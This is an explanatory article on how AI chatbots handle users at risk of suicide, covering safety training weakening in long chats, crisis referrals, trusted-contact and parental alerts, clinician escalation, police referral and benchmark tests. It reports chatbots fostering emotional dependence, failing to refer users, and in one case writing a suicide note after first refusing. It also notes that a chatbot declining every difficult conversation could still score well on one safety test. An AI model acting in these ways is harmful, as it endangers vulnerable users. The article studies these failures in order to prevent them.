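The gap between the best and worst products is too wide to dismiss, but the exact figures are less reliable. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but Liao and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the labels GPT-5.4 gave to the conversations. Two of the six disagreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most in companion apps when users had a plan. GPT-5.4 also comes from the company that makes GPT-5.5, and it may flag more harm simply because a conversation is more explicit. The study does not report how harm changed from one turn to the next, so we cannot tell whether the products started badly or got worse.

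### Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI did not explain the mechanism in detail, but several are plausible. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which at the start is one alarming message. Two hundred messages later, the disclosure is a small part of a long text full of in-jokes, confidences and the model's own earlier concessions, all of which make another agreeable reply more likely. The product may also have dropped the oldest messages, including the disclosure, to save space. If developers train and test mostly on short exchanges,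 they will have had few chances to correct the model's behavior in long ones.

Long conversations would be riskier even if nothing weakened. Suppose that each reply has a 0.5% chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such reply in a conversation of *n* replies is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which is about 5% for ten replies and 63% for 200. A model that looks excellent reply by reply can therefore still fail most of the people who talk to it all night.

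In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. This is a real improvement, but the announcement does not specify whether the figure refers to replies or whole conversations, a distinction that matters a lot, as the calculation above shows. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate. It also introduced safety summaries that carry signs of danger into later conversations, so this information is no longer necessarily lost when the user opens a new chat.

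OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. This helps if the first model has started agreeing with the user. But the second model presumably still receives much of the same conversation, including anything the first one conceded, and the user may notice a sudden change of tone. The audit's results on newer versions are a reason to test how the second model responds after the user declines help, as well as after a first disclosure.

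Break reminders are the simplest measure. ChatGPT shows them during very long sessions, and they may help someone who has lost track of time or who is manic and has not slept. They suit a suicidal user less well, because a reminder can read as a dismissal, and taking the break may leave the person alone with the thoughts they were trying to escape. A reminder also doesn't correct anything that has gone wrong in the conversation, which resumes where it stopped when the user returns. OpenAI's announcements give no figures on whether people take the breaks or feel better for them.

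For someone at risk, a better reminder would start with questions about whether they are safe and who is with them, and then suggest sleep or company. The product should also add the essential facts back into the model's context at regular intervals: what the person disclosed, when, and which kinds of help they have turned down.

### What to do after a refusal

Gatekeeper training suggests finding out why the person is reluctant and addressing that, rather than repeating the referral or dropping it. Nepal and colleagues stress that nobody has tested how persistent a chatbot should be. Only one of the rules that follow from their audit has been tested in anything close to a direct trial.

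When a user declines help and keeps talking, the rule is to ask what stands in the way. On Koko, Jaroszewski and colleagues randomly assigned users to see a list of crisis services, either alone or followed by a question about how likely they were to use it. Anyone who did not answer "very likely" could pick a reason and read a short response. People worried about a police visit, for example, read that such visits were very rare. Among those who answered the follow-up, 48.9% of the group asked the extra questions had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the group shown only the list. However, only 41.3% of participants answered, and one of the three researchers had co-founded Koko. If no one who failed to answer had used a crisis service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

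Van der Burgt and colleagues then tried a similar approach with 1,222 visitors to the Dutch helpline's site who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to make contact. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, while the other half read general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message and 35.7% of those who read general advice clicked through to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message slightly raised people's stated likelihood of making contact later.

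The two results are consistent if asking the question helps people more than the tailored text that follows. Koko compared asking with not asking and found a benefit. In the Dutch trial, everyone got the question, and tailored text added no benefit. About a third of those who finished the Dutch trial clicked through, compared with the usual share of fewer than 10%. But they had volunteered for a study, and its last page offered only two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", so the comparison proves little. Neither trial used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, which might handle an unusual reason better than a menu or might argue the point badly.

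The other rules are sensible but untested:

- **Keep asking about safety.** One answer does not last the whole evening, so the chatbot should ask what has changed instead of repeating the same question in every reply.
- **Vary the offer.** On Koko, 13.7% of those who gave reasons said they had no phone, so a number to ring was useless to them. Someone who "just wants to chat" may accept a text line, and someone who fears strangers may accept a cousin.
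- **Return to help after a change of subject.** Talking about something else can be a good way to get through an urge, so the chatbot should go along with it. After a disclosure of intent, it should check on the person again soon and always before the conversation ends. After a passing mention of passive thoughts, one later check may be enough.
- **Do not become the only support.** The chatbot can agree to keep talking without suggesting that it is all the person needs. A company that profits from long sessions has a reason to blur that line, so it should measure how often its model does so.

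Suppose a student has said she has suicidal thoughts but no plan, and she declines a crisis line. The chatbot could write: "We can keep talking. Has anything changed since you told me you had no plan? What puts you off the crisis line?" If she says her flatmates would hear her, it can suggest texting the line or asking one of the flatmates to sit with her. If she would rather talk about a television series, it can do that for a while, then ask how she is feeling and whether texting someone seems easier now.

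If the user refuses help again and her risk is low, the chatbot should stop pressing for now. If she later writes that she has a plan after all, the chatbot should open its next reply with the emergency number, even though she has refused help before.

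## Bringing in other people: crisis lines, relatives, clinicians and emergency services

A chatbot can keep asking about someone's safety, but it takes another person to sit with them, lock away anything dangerous or drive them to a doctor. A product can involve other people in at least six ways, which the table lists roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Step | Who decides | What the other person learns | Consent | How it can fail |
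|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a crisis line | The user | Whatever the user tells them | The user chooses to call | The user never calls |
| Warm handoff to a counsellor | The user, after an offer | A summary the user has approved | Given at that moment | Nobody is free, or the user leaves while waiting |
| Alert to a person the user chose | Company reviewers | That suicide came up in a worrying way | Given in advance | The user never set it up, or the contact misses the alert |
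| Alert to a parent | Company reviewers | The type of concern | Given when parent and child link accounts | There is no link, or the parent is part of the problem |
| Call from a clinician | The service's clinicians | That the person may be suicidal | Given on joining the service | The person does not answer |
| Emergency services | A clinician or the company | Who and where the person is, and why they may be in danger | Often none | The visit arrives too late, or frightens or injures the person |

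The order would change for some people. For a girl whose father hits her, alerting her parents may be the most dangerous option in the table. A product also should not work through the options one at a time, because someone who has already hurt themselves needs an ambulance first.

### Crisis lines and warm handoffs

When a chatbot names a crisis line, it shares nothing about the user with anyone and leaves the user to decide whether to make contact, so the referral has no effect unless the user acts on it. ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in it before her death, and NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the line. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some hotlines call the police when they judge that a caller is in imminent danger, even if the caller did not choose this. A chatbot therefore shouldn't promise a frightened user that a hotline will never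 involve the police.

In a warm handoff, the first helper connects the person directly to the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on human providers that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They leave open whether a chatbot can make a "warm" handoff.

If the user agreed, the product could open a text session with a crisis counsellor in the same window, pass on a short summary that the user had read and corrected, and keep the chatbot available until the counsellor replied. The user would not have to find somewhere private to talk or explain everything again, and the software would not be hard to build. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR she would like something similar, in which a trained person joins the conversation, asks what is going on and offers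 to help.

Finding enough counsellors to take handoffs from chatbots would be hard. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and one in ten accepted a handoff, crisis lines would have about 26,000 extra conversations a day. Somebody would have to pay for them, and users who had to wait 40 minutes in a queue might feel rejected again. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support.

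A product should also offer to connect people to a human rather than force it on them, because the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were sharply divided about being connected immediately.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. According to the launch announcement and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works as follows:

1. An adult with a personal account names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. Business and education workspaces do not have the feature.
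2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept. If they decline or do not answer, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to start.
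5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app. It gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.

Users can remove their contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves.

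The user agrees in advance, probably when calmer, and gets a warning before any employee reviews the conversation. Warning them first is honest and lets them tell the contact themselves, but it also gives a frightened person time to change their mind and presumably delete the contact. An hour is quick for a company reviewing sensitive conversations but slow for someone who may act within minutes. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system.

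The short alert protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact with a difficult judgment. A sister who learns only that suicide came up cannot tell whether her brother mentioned an old attempt or has a plan for tonight. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask him plainly whether he is thinking of ending his life and then whether he might act today or soon. If she cannot reach him, she can try another way of contacting him or another person he trusts, and she should call emergency services if he may be in immediate danger. OpenAI also assures her that she is not responsible for keeping him safe.

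This is good advice. But the reviewer who assessed the conversation knows more about the immediate danger than the sister does, and the alert does not include that information. OpenAI could let users decide in advance whether to share one more fact, such as whether the reviewer saw signs of a plan.

### Whether anyone uses it

OpenAI has not published how many people have set up a trusted contact, how many alerts it has sent or what happened after them. A spokesperson told NPR only that there had been "good adoption".

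The number of people who sign up probably matters more than anything else in the design. Suppose that 1,000 people in danger talk to ChatGPT, with these invented rates:

- 5% have a contact who has accepted, which leaves 50 people.
- The monitoring flags 90% of them, or 45.
- Reviewers confirm 80% of the flags, or 36.
- Half of those contacts see the alert and reach the person in time, which is 18.

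With perfect monitoring, contacts would reach 20 people instead of 18. If a fifth of users had a contact, they would reach 72.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) suggests that sign-up is the weak point of the feature, Trusted Contact. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a notice about it. A colleague who created a new account saw no mention of it either, and when she asked ChatGPT's voice mode, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

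Wilcox thinks offering the option to everyone before an emergency would be ideal. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found it simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Her organisation runs peer support groups for people who have been suicidal. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members asked for an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

Those people already knew how much another person can help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, because they often believe they are a burden. She doubts that a bot can help someone work out whom to name as well as a trained clinician can. Wilcox adds that a suicidal person can switch to another account, and that an unaccepted invitation could further strain the relationship with the person invited.

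OpenAI could reduce some of these problems by asking every adult to name a trusted contact at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery asks for an emergency contact. Because everyone would be asked, the request wouldn't imply anything about a particular person. The feature would still leave out other kinds of distress, since its help page refers only to suicide. If an adult had almost stopped eating, or believed that strangers were following them, their trusted contact might never be notified.

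### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental alerts before Trusted Contact, as part of the parental controls it launched in September 2025. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and the company's pages about Trusted Contact.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | One adult the user chose | One parent or guardian with a linked account |
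| Who can start the arrangement | The user | The parent or the teenager |
| What can lead to an alert | Talk of suicide | Self-harm, disordered eating, or losing an account over violence |
| Human review before the alert | Yes | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating; may differ for lost accounts |
| Warning to the user before review | Yes | None described |
| Transcript in the alert | No | No |
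| Who can end it | Either person | Either person, but the parent learns if the teenager does |

The alerts about eating improve on the adult feature, because a teenager can be in medical danger without wanting to die. The third kind of alert is more recent. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), since July 2026 OpenAI has told parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

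Parental alerts require a link between the parent's and teen's accounts. OpenAI places some users in a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), but nobody receives alerts about those without a linked parent. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as an adult. After that, nobody receives alerts about an 18-year-old who has just left home until they set up a trusted contact.

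Letting teenagers unlink their accounts is a reasonable compromise. Making the link compulsory would push some towards other chatbots, and a parent who learns that their child has unlinked has a reason to ask why. The compromise does not help a child who is afraid of the parent. Leaving the transcript out of an alert limits what a hostile parent learns, but the words "self-harm" may be enough to start a row. Since each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, OpenAI could let them name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

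OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" in February 2026 but again gave no figures. In *Introducing parental controls*, the company said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

### A clinician who calls: the Sona study

Most products only issue an alert. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) describe a service in which a human clinician contacts the user within minutes. They believe theirs is the first published account of such a system in a generative mental health chatbot. The chatbot, Sona, supports wellbeing through voice or text conversations. The researchers recruited US adults through online research panels, and some of them work for the company behind Sona.

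All participants began with the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Its ninth item asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The chatbot did not word or score it. Any answer above "not at all" raised an alert. The participant saw crisis numbers and a message that someone would contact them, and the clinical team got a notice in a shared Slack channel.

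The first available clinician took the case and called the participant. The clinician asked four screening questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who answered yes to any of them was then asked whether they were thinking of killing themselves right now. A positive screen led to a fuller assessment and, where appropriate, a safety plan. If the participant did not pick up, the team emailed resources and made up to three more calls over three days.

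In the second phase, the team added a classifier by instructing Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suicidal thoughts, self-harm or danger to others. It read the whole transcript after each conversation. It could use notes on earlier conversations to interpret the latest one, but could not raise an alert based on those notes alone. The team also began contacting people by text message.

| | Phase 1 (April 2026) | Phase 2 (July 2026) |
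|---|---:|---:|
| People who completed the screening | 624 | 650 |
| Reported suicidal thoughts at the start | 81 (13.0%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| People who set off at least one alert | 81 (13.0%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Average time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42.4%) |
| People who completed the phone or text screening | 22 | 53 |
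| Of those, thinking of killing themselves at that moment | 0 | 1 |

In phase 2, the questionnaire triggered 234 alerts over 30 days and conversations triggered 50. Only people with at least mild depression or anxiety could join that phase, so a higher rate of suicidal thoughts was to be expected.

Getting a clinician on the phone quickly was feasible. But the 11.5-minute average covers only 91 of the 284 alerts and is measured from detection. Because the classifier ran only after the conversation ended, someone who mentioned suicide at the start of a long chat could have waited much longer, with only Sona's replies in the meantime. Clinicians worked around the clock on weekdays but not at weekends, when 16% of the conversational alerts arrived.

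Reaching people was much harder. Of the 172 people in phase 2, the clinicians never reached 99 and screened fewer than a third. Text messages probably helped, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. The change between phases may have other causes too, because people in phase 2 could set off several alerts and get several chances to answer.

The most serious case shows that a person who does not respond may be at serious risk. One participant set off an alert at the start and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later they set off another, replied by text, and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. They declined a safety plan, and their emergency contact did not answer. The clinician requested a welfare check from the county crisis service, which sent the police. The participant told the officers they did not intend to kill themselves and did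 not go to hospital. The crisis service later followed up.

Nobody knows how many of the other unreached people were in similar danger. But in phase 2, 55 of the 99 kept using the app and had 546 more conversations with Sona between them. The chatbot could have asked them why they had not answered, or offered to arrange a call at a better time. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying such prompts.

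Of the 22 people who responded and were screened in phase 1, 15 answered no to all four questions, although each had just reported suicidal thoughts in the app. Some may have had only fleeting thoughts. Others may have been willing to report their thoughts in a questionnaire but not to a stranger on the phone. The researchers also warned everyone beforehand that an answer suggesting danger could lead to a call, which may have led some people to hide their thoughts from the start.

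Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people whom clinicians had contacted. They generally appreciated the contact, and one said it "made me respect the app more". Several were surprised by it, including some who remembered the warning. One was uncomfortable giving a relative's number to someone who had called unexpectedly. People who avoided the calls might have been less positive.

The classifier identified all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts in an outside set labelled by experts, and wrongly flagged two of the 309 clearly safe ones. This comparison left out ambiguous conversations, and the study could not measure how many disclosures the classifier missed in actual use.

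The study had no control group, so it is unknown whether the calls prevented any harm. Of the 83 people in phase 2 who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again after 30 days, 45 no longer reported them. But people often report fewer symptoms a month after a difficult period even without help, and 50 others never answered the second questionnaire. Most of the sample was also employed, and 60% of the people clinicians reached in phase 2 were already getting mental health support. Glasner and colleagues suggest that the service might help people who already have support more by involving their own therapist.

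### How many people a mass product would need

Sona's clinicians looked after 650 people at a time. If someone at OpenAI spent ten minutes on each of the 1.8 million people a week who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the company would need

1,800,000 × 10 minutes = 300,000 hours a week

At 40 hours each, that is 7,500 full-time reviewers. The figure leaves out holidays, training and the spare staff needed to meet a one-hour target at busy times.

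It also assumes that the system flags only the right people for review. The two-stage classifier described under detection would send reviewers about 2.7 million cases a week, only 56% of them correctly flagged. OpenAI would need about 11,400 reviewers, and the classifier would still miss some 260,000 people.

Recruiting enough reviewers would probably be harder than paying them. If each reviewer cost $80,000 a year, an invented figure, 7,500 of them would cost $600 million a year, or 50 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But they would have to be people who can judge suicide risk, across dozens of languages, and who can bear to do it all day.

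Smaller apps for people with mental health problems have far fewer users but many more alerts per user. The 650 people in Sona's second phase set off 50 conversational alerts in a month. At that rate, a million similar users would set off about 77,000 alerts a month. If each alert took a clinician 45 minutes, including failed calls and notes, the app would need around 360 full-time clinicians.

A company can reduce the work by having people review only the cases they can act on, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact. The user always sees a notice when a conversation goes to the reviewers, so users without a contact do not add to the queue. If a tenth of the 1.8 million had a contact, about 750 reviewers would be enough. OpenAI describes its team as small, which suggests that few people have a contact or that review requires much stronger signs than those OpenAI counted in its public estimate.

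### Sophie Rottenberg and the case for reporting

After Rottenberg died in February 2025, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, asked in an op-ed whether ChatGPT should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could step in. She also discussed this question in an interview with Crisis Now. A therapist may have to breach confidentiality when a patient's life is in imminent danger. Rottenberg's case is a good test of whether a chatbot should do the same, because so many people were in a position to help her.

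She had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, in the autumn of 2024. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. According to NPR, none of them knew that she was suicidal. She told ChatGPT that she was, after instructing it to act as a therapist named Harry. The log of their conversations runs to nearly 1,800 pages, mostly about recipes, job applications and similar topics.

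The chatbot praised Reiley's daughter for her courage and gave her a six-step list that included professional help, a safety plan and the crisis line. It did not assess her risk or ask why she would not tell her therapist. It first refused to write her suicide note, but later wrote it. Reiley told PBS in *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots* that her daughter used the chatbot "almost like an Instagram filter" to seem more composed to her family.

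A phone number does not seem to have been enough in this case. A brief message would have reached her parents, who lived in the same house and were already trying to help. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to other people and might still be alive.

But Rottenberg also hid her thoughts from a therapist who might have had to act on them. If that was partly why she hid them, she would probably have hidden them from a chatbot that reported too. Reiley and Whiteside both think she was deeply ashamed of her condition. If so, an alert would have revealed to her parents what she was trying to conceal. It might have saved her life, but she might have told the chatbot nothing if she had known about the alert in advance.

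Clinicians usually explain the limits of confidentiality before treatment starts, assess the danger in person and stay involved after they break a confidence. Someone who starts using ChatGPT to edit a CV has had no such explanation. A company that reported her months later, and then left her family to deal with the result, would be taking on the most intrusive part of a therapist's job without the warning, in-person assessment or follow-up that usually go with it.

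Trusted Contact launched 15 months after her death, and she would have had to opt in. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, says that without reporting her, the chatbot could have asked what made it hard to tell anyone, told her that many people have been through the same thing and found someone to trust, and helped her work out how to tell her therapist or her parents. A product could also offer to send the therapist a message that she had approved.

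Rottenberg's death is therefore a strong argument against stopping at a phone number, and a weaker one for reporting every adult who mentions suicide.

### Police referral and forced rescue

OpenAI treats danger to others and danger to oneself differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. When users are at risk of harming themselves, ChatGPT offers crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs them to seek emergency help. OpenAI may also notify parents.

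In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz, who also looked at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI, knew of no company that referred suicide or self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It presented them as a way of disrupting violent plots and did not break them down by type of threat, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The total may therefore include some suicidal people, such as someone who threatens to kill their family and then themselves.

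OpenAI cited an earlier case as evidence that its referrals help. According to the news report that Rijo summarises, OpenAI passed details of a Brazilian farmer's conversations to the FBI, which forwarded them to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police accused him of planning to kill his son and attack officers, and he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. A route through two governments would be too slow for most suicidal crises, and without the replies an officer could easily misread what someone meant.

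Clinicians call this kind of emergency intervention "active rescue", and it may go ahead against the person's wishes. It carries a risk of police violence, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that an earlier "high-risk" label may cause someone who is no longer in acute distress needless harm in the mental health system. Many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts specifically to prevent active rescue, and fear of a police visit was among the most common reasons Koko's users gave for being reluctant to use a crisis service.

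That silence can cancel out the benefit. Suppose that 1,000 people in danger confide in a chatbot, and that its replies and referrals avert serious harm to 50 of them. Sending the police to the most urgent cases would avert harm to another 20. But once people know about the policy, a share *s* of them stop confiding, and the total becomes

(1 − *s*) × 70

This falls below the original 50 when *s* is more than about 29%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out people hurt by the police visits. Counting them would lower the 29% limit. Nobody has measured how many people a reporting policy would deter from speaking, so a company that introduced one would be guessing at the most important figure.

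The argument from silence is much weaker once an attempt has begun. If a user writes that they have hurt themselves and then stops answering, perhaps nobody else knows, and the user may no longer be able to make a decision. A company that can identify and locate them then has good reason to call an ambulance without permission. It would have to tell all users beforehand, in plain words and outside the terms of service, that it might do this. It would also have to ask for medical responders rather than police wherever the local service allows it. If the user is still replying, the chatbot should press them to call for help and, if they cannot, ask whether it may alert someone for them.

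## Testing the safeguards and deciding whether to release

A company can test many of these safeguards on simulated users before real users depend on them. These tests now show quite well how a chatbot behaves in an invented crisis. But nobody has yet shown that a high score means fewer people come to harm, so a company deciding whether to launch has to work with incomplete evidence.

### How a crisis test works

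VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works:

1. Clinicians check the profiles of 100 fictional users, which include age, isolation and past suicidal thoughts. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none.
2. A language model plays each user in two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. It can leave if the chatbot stops being useful.
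3. A second language model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, with the most serious faults first.
4. The answers produce a rating on each of five points: whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and was honest about its limits.

Each rating is "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". The worst fault determines the rating, so a chatbot that responds kindly for 29 turns and shames the user in the last one gets the lowest rating for support. Developers can see which question the chatbot failed. In May 2026, a full test of one chatbot cost about $220, which even a small company can afford.

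In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version against human clinicians, using 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 24% of their ratings. The most common serious fault was failing to establish properly whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, which the automated judge found in half the conversations. It found information about possible suicide methods in only two.

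Older tests often had a single pass mark. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none of the 29 commercial chatbots in a 2025 study met the study's standard for an adequate response to suicide risk. That result is now dated, and a pass mark that every chatbot fails cannot distinguish a nearly adequate chatbot from a dangerous one.

### A teenager who pushes back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios covering suicide, eating disorders, abuse, medical questions and attachment to the chatbot. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the researchers continued the conversation in two versions, one where the simulated teenager agreed and one where they declined. The versions were identical up to that point, so the researchers could see how much the teenager's answer mattered.

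This produced 983 versions of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations. A language model judged the conversations on 22 criteria. The researchers ran every chatbot with and without a teen-aware system prompt, a set of standing instructions that gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first, avoid emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people.

| Criterion | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
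|---|---:|---:|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Keeping romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Not helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, probably because a model has to detect a hint before it can follow an instruction about it. Many of the improvements were partial. On emotional dependence, 67% of results with the prompt were "partly met", and only about 18% fully met the criterion.

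These rates are not the share of conversations that go wrong. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version, and there were about nine versions of each. If a chatbot failed 10% of the time in each of nine independent versions, it would fail the scenario

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

of the time. The real versions share their openings, so the effect is smaller, but a 52% failure rate still doesn't mean that half of all hints go unanswered.

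The comparisons between copies are more informative, and they show increases in failures that a company will miss if it tests only with cooperative users. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on mental health diagnosis, medication advice and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points without the prompt and by 4 to 10 points with it. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it.

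Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan everything the criterion required, 58% failed. When it planned every required step, 14% failed. Some cases in that last group may have been easier, but the gap suggests that developers should train models to plan a response as well as to recognise danger. When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step in its reasoning, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused it.

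### Good at spotting distress

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME on 9 October, reported that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research appears to be DistressBench, and its results are less alarming than that summary. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) went further, saying that models failed to refer users in about 35% of test conversations.

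But the study's 35.3% counts any recommended step that a model missed after recognising the crisis, and only 5.5% of the cases that Rein and colleagues checked offered no route to human help at any point. If that sample is typical, then

0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 1.9%

of the conversations with a fully recognised crisis contained no referral at all.

Other results are more worrying. The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks and the best earned 88.4%, while answers that clinicians edited with access to the checklist earned 98.7%. The median model met every item on the checklist in only 2.3% of conversations. Models did barely better when the danger was more urgent.

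To find out why models left things out, the researchers showed them their own failed replies beside better ones. For 85% of the lost marks, the model did not prefer the reply that met the clinicians' criterion when it wasn't told the criterion, but could identify that reply when it was. The models therefore seem able to do most of what they left out. The experiment does not show whether their training has given them the wrong priorities or some of the clinicians' items matter less than the clinicians thought.

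### The same model in an app

Most of these tests reach the model through its programming interface, which other companies' software uses to connect to it, so they miss the safeguards in the consumer apps. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (March 2026) measured the difference in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They put the 30 questions from the 2025 study by McBain and colleagues to five models, 100 times through each route. The table shows how often the models directly answered the questions that clinicians considered riskiest to answer.

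| Model | Very high risk, interface | Very high risk, app | High risk, interface | High risk, app |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude | 48% | 0% | 95% | 61% |
| Gemini | 16% | 14% | 65% | 85% |
| Grok | 43% | 3% | 99% | 18% |
| Llama | 17% | 0.2% | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 24.8% | 4.6% | 80.1% | 48.4% |

Overall, the apps were much more cautious than the interface. But ChatGPT answered the riskiest questions more often in its app, as did Gemini with high-risk questions, so no simple correction can turn an interface score into an app score.

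VERA-MH, SAFE-Teen, DistressBench and the audit of 17 chatbots all tested models outside the consumer apps. Their scores are most relevant to a deployer that builds on a model and adds few safeguards. Such a deployer can't assume that its game or homework helper will be as careful as the Claude app. Cantor and colleagues used no system prompt, so products with their own safety instructions probably fall between the two columns. The team suggests that AI companies give researchers a stable way to test the consumer products themselves.

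The comparison also shows that a safeguard can block help. When the researchers wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok gave direct advice all 100 times through the interface but never in the app. If they had tested only dangerous questions, the app would have seemed a clear improvement.

### What OpenAI's system cards measure

Developers publish their testing methods and results in documents called system cards. In October 2025, OpenAI added two tests to its usual ones on self-harm. The "mental health" test covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the "emotional reliance" test covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not describe ordinary use.

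OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, allows a comparison of three versions of its faster "Instant" model. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
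| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

A company deciding whether to launch a model should compare it with the one already in use, because users will keep that model if the company waits. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which did much better than the August model, even though it did worse than the October model it was replacing. Its failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on delusions and mania, and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance, though some of the change could be chance.

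The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is also narrow. A language model checks only whether a reply contains anything the company's policy forbids, so a chatbot that politely declined every difficult conversation could score very well.

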